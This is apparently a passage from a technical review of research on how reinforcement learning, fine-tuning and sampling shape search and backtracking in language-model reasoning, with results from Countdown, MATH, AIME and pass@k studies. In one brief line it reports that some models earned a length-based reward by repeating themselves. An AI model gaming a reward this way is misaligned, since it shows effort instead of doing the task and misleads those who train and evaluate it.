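Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, changed models' reasoning behavior before reinforcement learning and measured the effect. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same PPO procedure for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but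 Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the answers: verification (checking a result), backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). The Qwen base model showed all four more often than the Llama base model. Even Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times larger than that Llama model, rarely backtracked. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also reports that different base models follow distinct patterns when developers train them this way.

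Qwen and Llama differ in many respects, so this comparison alone cannot show that the behaviours mattered. Gandhi and colleagues therefore *primed* Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed chosen behaviours. They then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Five sets of examples contained backtracking, either alone or with other behaviours, and with each of them Llama improved greatly and matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with two control sets, one with empty reasoning and the other with placeholder tokens as long as the real reasoning.

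Another set showed all four behaviours but contained only solutions with wrong answers, and it worked as well as the set with correct solutions. In the model primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two.

These comparisons are evidence that the examples caused the differences in results, because only the examples changed while the base model, task and reward stayed the same. The placeholder control shows that longer output alone was not enough. The wrong-answer set makes it unlikely that Llama improved by copying correct solutions.

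The experiment does not show which part of the examples produced the effect. Every set with real reasoning included backtracking, so it is unclear whether verification alone would have been enough. The placeholder examples contained no arithmetic, and any coherent reasoning about Countdown might have worked better. Correct solutions without wrong turns would have been a better control. Countdown also suits trial and error particularly well, because checking an attempt takes only a little arithmetic.

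A further experiment tested the effect of pretraining data. The researchers found little backtracking or verification in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. They then had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite documents from one of the collections, OpenWebMath, as questions with reasoning and answers. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and the other with almost none. Llama improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the rich set, but it improved little after pretraining on the other.

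This control is stronger than the placeholder control because both sets contained real mathematics. It shows that next-token training can supply the habits that reinforcement learning later strengthens, but not that Qwen acquired them from ordinary web text, since a capable model had rewritten the documents and concentrated the behaviours in them.

A model can keep searching after it stops commenting on its attempts. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found one that worked, without commenting on the failures. Counting explicit verification would have shown a decline even though the model was still generating and rejecting candidates.

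### Learning from complete searches

A year earlier, *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to search in writing through next-token prediction on text that contains searches. They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 Countdown problems. Each example recorded a search by one of 12 programs, which used breadth-first or depth-first search with simple heuristics. The text listed each state the program explored, each move to another branch and each check against the target.

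One example starts with 74, 24, 36 and 44 and has a target of 18. The program first tries several subtractions, including 74 − 44 = 30. It follows that branch for one more step, where its results include 36 − 24 = 12, then explores four other branches. When it returns, it computes 30 − 12 = 18, the target. A direct solution would include only the successful branch.

A second model of the same design learned only from direct solutions to the same problems, for the same number of training steps. It solved 25.73% of problems with new sets of input numbers, while the model trained on searches solved 51.27%, even though only 57% of the search model's training examples reached the target. The search model also had to do the arithmetic itself, whereas the programs that produced its training data were given the result of each move.

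This is strong evidence that a model can learn written search from prediction without reward, much as Ma and Sojoudi proved for their small transformer. The search model also produced much longer answers, so part of its advantage came from extra computation. But the direct-solution model had no examples of what to do after a failed attempt, so it had no way to use extra tokens productively.

Gandhi and colleagues then improved the search model with two methods. In STaR, they repeatedly sampled solutions from the model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. In APA, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, they used a reward based on correctness and length. STaR raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and APA by about 6. Both resulting models made fewer arithmetic errors and visited fewer states before finding a solution.

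The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems that the original searches had failed on, and about 4% of 10,000 harder problems that none of the 12 programs could solve. The APA model's choice of states resembled the programs' choices less than before, so training with reward did more than restore the programs' strategies. Still, the larger gain on ordinary test problems came from training the model on complete searches.

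### How many wrong turns to show

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, ran the comparison that the priming experiments lacked. They fine-tuned models on solutions with a fixed number of wrong turns, including none, and then applied reinforcement learning. After each wrong turn, the solution went back to the last sound step and continued from there. Besides Countdown, they used Sudoku and Arc 1D, in which a model must infer the rule that changes one row of coloured cells into another. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, the final accuracies were:

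| Wrong turns in each example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, reinforcement learning only | 23.4% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

On Countdown, the model was less accurate after training on direct solutions than with no example solutions. Solutions with one wrong turn raised accuracy by 30.8 points over direct solutions. One wrong turn was also best for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The newer Qwen3.5-2B gave the same order, with 47.6% accuracy for one wrong turn and 35.2% for none.

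Output length cannot explain all of this. On Countdown, outputs averaged 109 tokens with no wrong turns, 796 with one and 745 with three. The last two are similar in length but differ by more than 37 points in accuracy. One possible reason is that a model trained on examples with exactly three wrong turns learns to make three, whether or not the problem requires them.

On Arc 1D, training on examples helped, but including backtracking in them did not. The examples demonstrated useful transformation rules, which probably mattered more than learning to recover from errors. In Sudoku, both Qwen models did best with five wrong turns in the examples, and Llama did best with ten. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples, but three tasks are limited evidence for that rule. The smaller Qwen model also scored zero on Sudoku with one wrong turn and with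 ten, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 20.8% and 28.0%, which suggests that training was unstable.

They also found that a model's own wrong solutions were about as useful for priming as its correct ones on most tasks, provided each solution was paired with its own question. When they paired questions with solutions to other questions, reinforcement learning barely improved the model. It learned the form of backtracking but not how to check its results. In one Countdown answer after this training, the model wrote "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", went back a step, arrived at 933 and declared that it matched the problem, but the formula it gave as its answer equals −1,377.

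Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solved 25.74% of MATH problems after training on solutions with one wrong turn, compared with 20.78% after training on direct solutions. But a much stronger model had rewritten the solutions to add the wrong turns, so its phrasing or explanations may have contributed to the gain.

### Rewarding exploration

Developers can also encourage search through the reward itself. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, call their method reinforcement learning via self-play (RLSP). It adds an exploration reward that does not depend on whether the answer is correct:

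R(x, y) = α · correct(x, y) + (1 − α) · R_ex(x, y)

Here correct(x, y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α was 0.8. The simplest version of R_ex is −C/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and C is a positive constant. If C is 100, lengthening an answer from 200 tokens to 1,000 raises the total reward by 0.08, a tenth of the 0.8 that a correct answer adds. Further lengthening adds less and less.

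Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with and without the length term in the reward. When the reward was for correctness alone, the model's answers did not grow longer and showed no signs of search. Adding the length term led the model to backtrack, verify results and try alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with the correctness reward alone, wrote longer answers in mathematics but not in programming. How readily a base model searches can therefore depend on the kind of problem.

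The length term in the reward doesn't specify backtracking, so that behavior must come from somewhere else. Ye and colleagues note that backtracking and self-correction already occur in pretraining data, though less often than direct solutions. Rewarding length probably makes these patterns more common because they take more tokens.

But an answer's length is a poor measure of how much the model searched. In one of their examples, the model found the correct probability, 1/2, in step 7 and then took 16 more steps to derive it again in other ways. Some models earned the length reward by repeating themselves. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o score the effort and creativity of each answer instead for the full training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

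That full training began with supervised fine-tuning on examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an existing reasoning model. Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 50.6% to 70.2%, and reinforcement learning with the exploration reward then raised it to 73.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating QwQ's examples. Ye and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the same fine-tuned model when it is rewarded only for correctness, so the exploration reward may not have caused the remaining 3.2-point gain.

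### One long attempt or several short ones

A model that backtracks uses tokens it could have used for independent attempts. In the earlier example of retrying, five independent attempts, each with a 0.2 chance of success, include a right answer 67.2% of the time, whether the model makes them in sequence or in parallel. Backtracking does better than independent attempts only if later attempts make use of earlier ones.

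Suppose a puzzle has five possible first moves, of which one is right. A model that never repeats a failed move will find the right one within five attempts. Five separate runs that each pick a move at random will find it only 67.2% of the time. Backtracking can also save tokens because the model can return to a correct intermediate step, whereas a separate run has to start again. Parallel attempts are better protected against misreading the puzzle at the start, because a single long answer may carry that mistake through all its retries.

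Ye and colleagues compared taking the most common of several answers from the original model with taking a single answer from the model after RLSP training, using an average budget of 8,192 tokens per problem. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 61.8% with a vote among 16 answers and 73.4% after RLSP training. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 20% with a vote among 8 answers and 23.3% after training, a difference of one problem out of 30.

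This comparison changes two things at once, because the parallel attempts came from an untrained model and the long ones from a trained model. The supervised examples alone had already raised Llama to 70.2%, above the vote's result. A fair test would have the same trained model use the same number of tokens for either one long answer or several short ones. It should also choose the final answer by the same method, since voting is weaker than checking each candidate.

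Other studies also give no reason to assume that longer reasoning is always the better use of tokens. Cai and colleagues cite findings that longer traces alone do not consistently improve accuracy, including work by Qin and colleagues on Countdown and Sudoku. Longer reasoning can also be combined with sampling several answers. R1-Zero already backtracked within its answers, but taking the most common of 16 answers still raised its AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, using about 16 times as many tokens.

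## Models compared before and after reinforcement learning

R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model and solves far more problems at the first attempt. The higher accuracy could come from *sharpening*, in which reinforcement learning raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, or from *expansion*, in which the trained model solves problems that were beyond the base model. Both would raise accuracy on single answers, so researchers compare the two models over many attempts at each problem.

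### Counting the problems a model can solve

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random set of k answers would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

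Two models' curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 0.1 chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, its chance is 0.6 on eight of them and zero on the other two:

| Attempts, k | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 34% | 81% | 100% |
| Trained model | 48% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

With one attempt, the trained model is nearly five times as accurate as the base model. It no longer solves two problems that the base model can solve, but this only shows in the scores at k = 16, where the base model overtakes it.

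No number of failures proves that a model cannot solve a problem. The softmax gives every token some probability, so any model would eventually write a correct solution by chance. If a model fails 256 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. Whether an ability counts as new after reinforcement learning therefore depends on how many attempts the base model was given.

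### Where base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

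The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 new problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and coverage fell mostly after that. By the end, coverage had fallen by a net of about 43 problems. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms raised pass@1 by similar amounts and left pass@256 within about two points of the base model's, sometimes slightly above it.

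The trained models solved few problems that their starting models did not. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid argument for 24 of them. On the AIME, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

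One of the base model's AIME answers shows written search before any reinforcement learning. The problem describes what the 900 residents of a town own and asks how many own all four items. The model set up an equation, got a negative number of residents, treated this as an error and started again. The second attempt ended in the contradiction 900 = 1924, so it tried a different approach and got 73, the correct answer. It abandoned both failed attempts because of a check on the result, so it was doing more than imitating the wording of a retry. But the researchers had picked this answer from 2,048 samples, and the last attempt contains two arithmetic errors of 100 that happen to cancel.

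They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. The answers resembled those the base model was already most likely to give, though this test covered only two problems.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, which solved all 29 at least once.

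This result supports sharpening less strongly than it seems to. The base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single samples, so it only narrowly missed many of them with greedy decoding. Even with no exceptions among 29 problems, the base model could still fail on up to about 10% of such problems in 64 attempts. Problems that the base model never solves would be a harder test, but GSM8K contains few of them for a model trained on mathematics.

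Much of the evidence for sharpening also comes from small or short training runs. Verma, who titled a chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", worked with one or a few GPUs. The longest run in the Omni-MATH experiment lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

The fall in coverage fits Wang and colleagues' proof that policy gradients reduce variety, but reduced randomness is not the whole cause. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, until its output was as random as the base model's, but its coverage was still lower. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

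### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, a better way of sampling from that model might do the same job. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the *power distribution*, which makes the probability of a whole answer x proportional to

p(x)^α

where p(x) is its probability under the base model. They mostly used α = 4, which makes an answer that was twice as probable as another 16 times as probable.

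Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works on one token at a time. On the six-place map, suppose the model starts with B 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely wrong ways, so each of these complete answers has a probability of 0.2. The other 40% of the time, it starts with C and always continues correctly to F. At a temperature of 1/4, the relative weights of the first moves are 0.6⁴ for B and 0.4⁴ for C, so the model chooses C only 16% of the time. The power distribution weights complete answers, which gives 3 × 0.2⁴ for B and 0.4⁴ for C. C's share is then 84%, because each answer that starts with B is less likely than the one that starts with C.

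Computing the power distribution exactly would require adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from distributions of this kind:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. A program picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. The program replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]), where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
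4. After ten such proposals, the model adds the next block.

This is external search as defined earlier, because the program generates alternatives, evaluates them by their probability under the base model, and chooses accordingly. It has no information about whether an answer is correct.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
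| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

The researchers had trained the GRPO models only on mathematics. Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics for the Qwen model and beat it in programming. Unlike GRPO, it also kept the base model's coverage at large k.

Lowering the temperature alone gave the Qwen model 19.4 of the 25.2 points it gained in mathematics over ordinary sampling, so the search added only 5.8. Power sampling also needed about 8.8 times as many tokens. For Phi, GRPO was easy to beat because it barely improved on the starting model.

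The Qwen model's answers averaged 600 tokens before GRPO training and 671 after, so it had not learned to write anything like R1's long chains of thought. Power sampling therefore rivals a short training run that mostly makes good short answers more likely, but it has not matched a reasoning model.

Even so, the result suggests that a base model's probabilities can be used to evaluate its own answers, because favouring likely answers would not help if they were no more often correct than unlikely ones. The base model can supply both the candidate answers and a rough score for each, while the program goes back and compares them.

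### When training widens coverage

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that sharpening depends on when reinforcement learning begins. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied GRPO directly to those copies. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32.

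When the researchers followed the usual order and began with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, pass@32 rose substantially. Reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly but still raised pass@1. The researchers suggest that a model refines the solutions it has already seen for the training questions, and has to find its own if it has seen none.

The largest k tested was 32, however, and a rise at that point doesn't rule out a crossing at a larger k. In the ten-problem example, the trained model is far ahead at k = 4 even though it can no longer solve two of the problems. Results also varied between runs on the earliest checkpoints, and the reported figures leave out the runs that failed to improve.

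Supervised fine-tuning cannot be the whole cause of sharpening either, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A more likely explanation is how much the starting model could already do. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of the Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts, so training could add fewer solvable problems and had more to lose. An early checkpoint that is right 2% of the time has much more room to improve.

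Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Bansal and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining considerably increased the gain from reinforcement learning on those problems. Making the model four times as large raised accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning stayed about the same.

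GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplied solutions written by a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 teacher solutions to such problems, then ran GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty.

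Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, solved 90 of the 170 problems it had failed before, but failed 21 that it had previously solved.

The reward may have contributed little to the improvement. The teacher's solutions contained things the models might never have found, and Cai, Fang and colleagues do not report a model that received the solutions without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one's answers, widened coverage without any reward. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k they tested.

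Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models was itself a distilled reasoning model, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. If the test cut off its answers or misread their format, some of the improvement may come from finishing before the cutoff or formatting answers correctly.

Longer reinforcement learning may also expand what a model can solve, as Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025), which Du and colleagues cite. But coverage on Omni-MATH kept falling as training went on, so duration alone is evidently not enough. Prolonged training probably helps only if the model keeps producing varied attempts and is still trained on problems that it sometimes solves.

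| Experiment | Starting point | Solutions from outside? | Largest k | Coverage at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Omni-MATH | Finished base model | No | 256 | Falls |
| Bansal and colleagues, direct | Unfinished base model | No | 32 | Rises |
| Bansal and colleagues, usual order | Same, after fine-tuning | Yes, before reinforcement learning | 32 | Falls slightly |
| Cai, Fang and colleagues | Five models, mostly post-trained | Yes, in every round | 256 | Rises |

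These papers' results conflict less than their titles would lead one to expect. Training a capable base model on reward alone tends to concentrate its outputs on solutions it already finds. Coverage grows when the model starts out weak but sometimes succeeds, or when someone supplies solutions it lacks.

### Why coverage does not measure search

A model could learn to search and still have a pass@k curve that looks as if training had only sharpened it. In the earlier example of retrying, suppose reinforcement learning trains the model to always make five perfectly checked attempts instead of answering directly. Its pass@1 becomes 67.2%, which equals the base model's pass@5, and both curves approach 100% as k grows. The trained model solves no new problems, but it carries out a written search that the base model did not.

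Pass@k also relies on an evaluator that the model may lack. Someone with the correct answers checks all k attempts and counts a success if any of them is right. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.1% on Omni-MATH under this scoring, but 10.2% when it had to give a single answer. Part of the gap exists because the model can generate a correct answer without recognising it, and a written search has to add that recognition.

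If a teacher's solutions introduce a theorem that a model didn't know, the model's coverage may grow even though it never compares two approaches. So we can't infer from expansion that a model has learned to search, or from sharpening that it hasn't. Tests that change a solution and measure the model's response, like the planted errors described earlier, give more direct evidence about search.

### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

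Pass@k does not account for answer length, and reasoning models typically write much longer answers. Their improvement over base models comes partly from better accuracy with the same number of tokens and partly from the ability to keep making progress over many more tokens. By a rough estimate for early reasoning models, the gain in accuracy at equal length was noticeable but modest, and the gain from longer reasoning was much larger. In one comparison, their chains of thought were about 30 times as long.

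In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, multiplying the computation used to answer by 100 raised accuracy on the AIME from roughly 20% to 80%. Multiplying the computation used for reinforcement learning by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. At that rate, multiplying reinforcement learning by ten improves accuracy about as much as tripling the computation used to answer. OpenAI's later model o3 fits this estimate, since it had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its performance with about a third as many tokens. But o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axes of the o1 charts.

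Reinforcement learning also gives a model the ability to use a long chain of thought, so it would be a mistake to treat its contribution as the smaller part. Without that ability, a base model given 30 times as many tokens may repeat itself or carry on from a wrong step. In the priming experiments, the ability depended on habits the model had before reinforcement learning, which reward then strengthened.

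The split also doesn't isolate search. A long chain of thought may be a single calculation with no alternatives, like the running products in Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment. An improvement at fixed length could come from searching more efficiently, for instance by abandoning bad attempts sooner. Isolating search would require counting distinct attempts and useful checks in answers of equal length.

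### What changes in the activations

Comparing activations before and after reinforcement learning could show whether training builds new mechanisms or uses existing ones. Du and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, through 13 checkpoints of GRPO on mathematics. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which is like the transcoders described earlier except that it reconstructs the activations it receives instead of predicting an MLP's output. They trained one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

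About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps. Those that weakened responded to things in the problem, such as objects and units.

The researchers then took the model from before GRPO and boosted the features that GRPO had strengthened. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly more than the 17.5% that GRPO had achieved. But accuracy regardless of format changed little, so most of the measured improvement came from putting answers in a format the grader could read. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps of GRPO.

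Training for a further 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy measured regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy, but adding them to the earlier model recovered little of the gain. A fixed adjustment can make a model start a new line, but it evidently can't carry out a calculation that changes at each step. None of these features concerned backtracking, so the study provides more evidence about early gains in accuracy than about search.

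### A direction that triggers backtracking

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that models distilled from R1 try many approaches and return to earlier steps, while base models reason more linearly. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this difference in Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model made from it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek trained the distilled model to imitate R1's answers, without reward, so the comparison shows the effect of learning from a reasoning model's text rather than the direct effect of reinforcement learning.

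The reasoning model first wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers ran both models over these same solutions and computed, for each model,

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall)

The first average came from positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The vectors from the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction.

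Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding its own vector did. Adding either vector to the base model had no such effect. The vector does not directly raise the logit for "wait", so it must act through later computation that the base model lacks, or at least doesn't use in this way.

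The base model plausibly represents something relevant to backtracking, perhaps doubt about the current step, and fine-tuning connects this representation to backtracking itself. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing. However, the base model was reading text written by a reasoning model, so its activations show that it registers the lead-up to a retry in that text but don't show that it would evaluate its own work this way.

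The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is active throughout the reasoning model's text, including where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Adding random noise also raised the count of "wait", but by less. Counting the word doesn't show how many of the extra retries were real.

### Supplying the right moment

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) had more success in steering base models. The method divides the difference between a base model and a reasoning model into two parts: a set of vectors, each of which makes the base model perform a particular kind of reasoning step, and a classifier taken from the reasoning model, which determines when to apply each vector. The base model writes all the text, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

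This steering recovered about 76% of the performance gap for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. For models distilled from R1, it recovered far less on average, and a substantial share only when the base model was large. That difference may explain why steering failed in the 8-billion-parameter base model that Ward and colleagues tested, since its reasoning version was distilled. It also agrees with the pass@k results, in which distillation added solutions and reinforcement learning mostly made existing ones more frequent.

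The title's claim that reasoning models learn "when" describes more than a minor change, because determining when to go back is a large part of evaluation in a written search. A base model that can backtrack on command but doesn't detect that its attempt has failed is like the model in the earlier example, which gains nothing by retrying without checking. The steered base model gets its timing from a classifier extracted from the reasoning model, so it uses at least some of the reasoning model's evaluation.

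A stricter test would also take the timing of backtracking from the base model. If a classifier built only from the base model's activations chose the moments equally well, that model would already contain the evaluation, and training would only have to connect it to backtracking. The direction that Ward and colleagues found is an obvious candidate for this signal, but it does not mark the moments cleanly enough to be used alone.

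## How well reasoning models search

A reasoning model can write attempts, checks and retries but still search badly. A good search covers the options, avoids repeats, returns to the right point after a failure and stops when it has an answer it has good reason to trust. Researchers have judged the written reasoning of trained models by standards like these, and some have also tested whether that reasoning affects the answer.

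### Wandering explorers

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives formal criteria for a systematic search. It treats a trace as a sequence of states, such as places on a map. Every step must be a permitted move (*validity*), and the trace must reach a goal (*effectiveness*). Every state must be needed (*necessity*), meaning that removing it would break the sequence or leave out a goal or a dead end.

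On the six-place map, the trace A, B, D, B, A, C, E, F meets all three criteria if backtracking is allowed. A second visit to D would be unnecessary. A jump from D straight to C would be invalid, though a reader might accept it as shorthand for going back through B and A.

These criteria apply only to what the model writes. The trace A, C, E, F passes even if the model memorised it, while a thorough search of a map with no route to F fails because it never reaches a goal. The definition is therefore more useful for finding faults than for deciding whether a model searches.

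The researchers had models solve eight kinds of computational problem in a fixed notation, so that a program could check each step for faults. Models skipped parts of the search space, backtracked to the wrong state, or gave conclusions that contradicted their own work. One problem was to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept retrying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B repeated the same loop about 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

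A short calculation shows how such lapses can go unnoticed on easy problems. Suppose a problem takes d two-way decisions and has m solutions, and at each decision the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli give its chance of success as

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95, this gives:

| Decisions, d | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 81% | 38% | 8% | 0.6% |
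| Ten solutions | 100% | 99% | 57% | 6% |

The formula treats the solutions as independent, although in a real tree they share branches. It still shows why a model that often overlooks branches can look reliable on a benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions.

In one test of coverage, six models had to list every distinct arrangement of a set of items, some of them identical. All six, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share as the number of arrangements grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. This is good evidence of incomplete coverage in models from the first half of 2025. But the task doesn't require models to judge candidates, so it tests only part of search. On the longest lists, the open models may also have reached their limit of 32,768 tokens.

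### Questioning, surprise and recovery

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared traces from two reasoning models with traces from ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. They used 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Gemini-2.5-Pro marked whether each trace contained behaviours typical of a conversation, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human's (a correlation of 0.756, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the increase in the share of traces with each behaviour, in percentage points, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace:

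| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering its own questions | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The adjustment for length matters because any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer text. R1 also showed these behaviours more often on harder problems. Kim and colleagues interpret them as a simulated debate between several perspectives. The data don't require that interpretation, since a single search process could also produce questions and changes of direction.

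They tested for a causal effect by steering a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8% and made the model verify and backtrack more. Steering in the opposite direction lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the unsteered model apparently relied on the feature very little.

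It is less clear that the extra searching caused the gain. Kim and colleagues estimated that less than a quarter of the improvement came through verification, backtracking and similar behaviours. The earlier caveat that Countdown suits trial and error applies here too.

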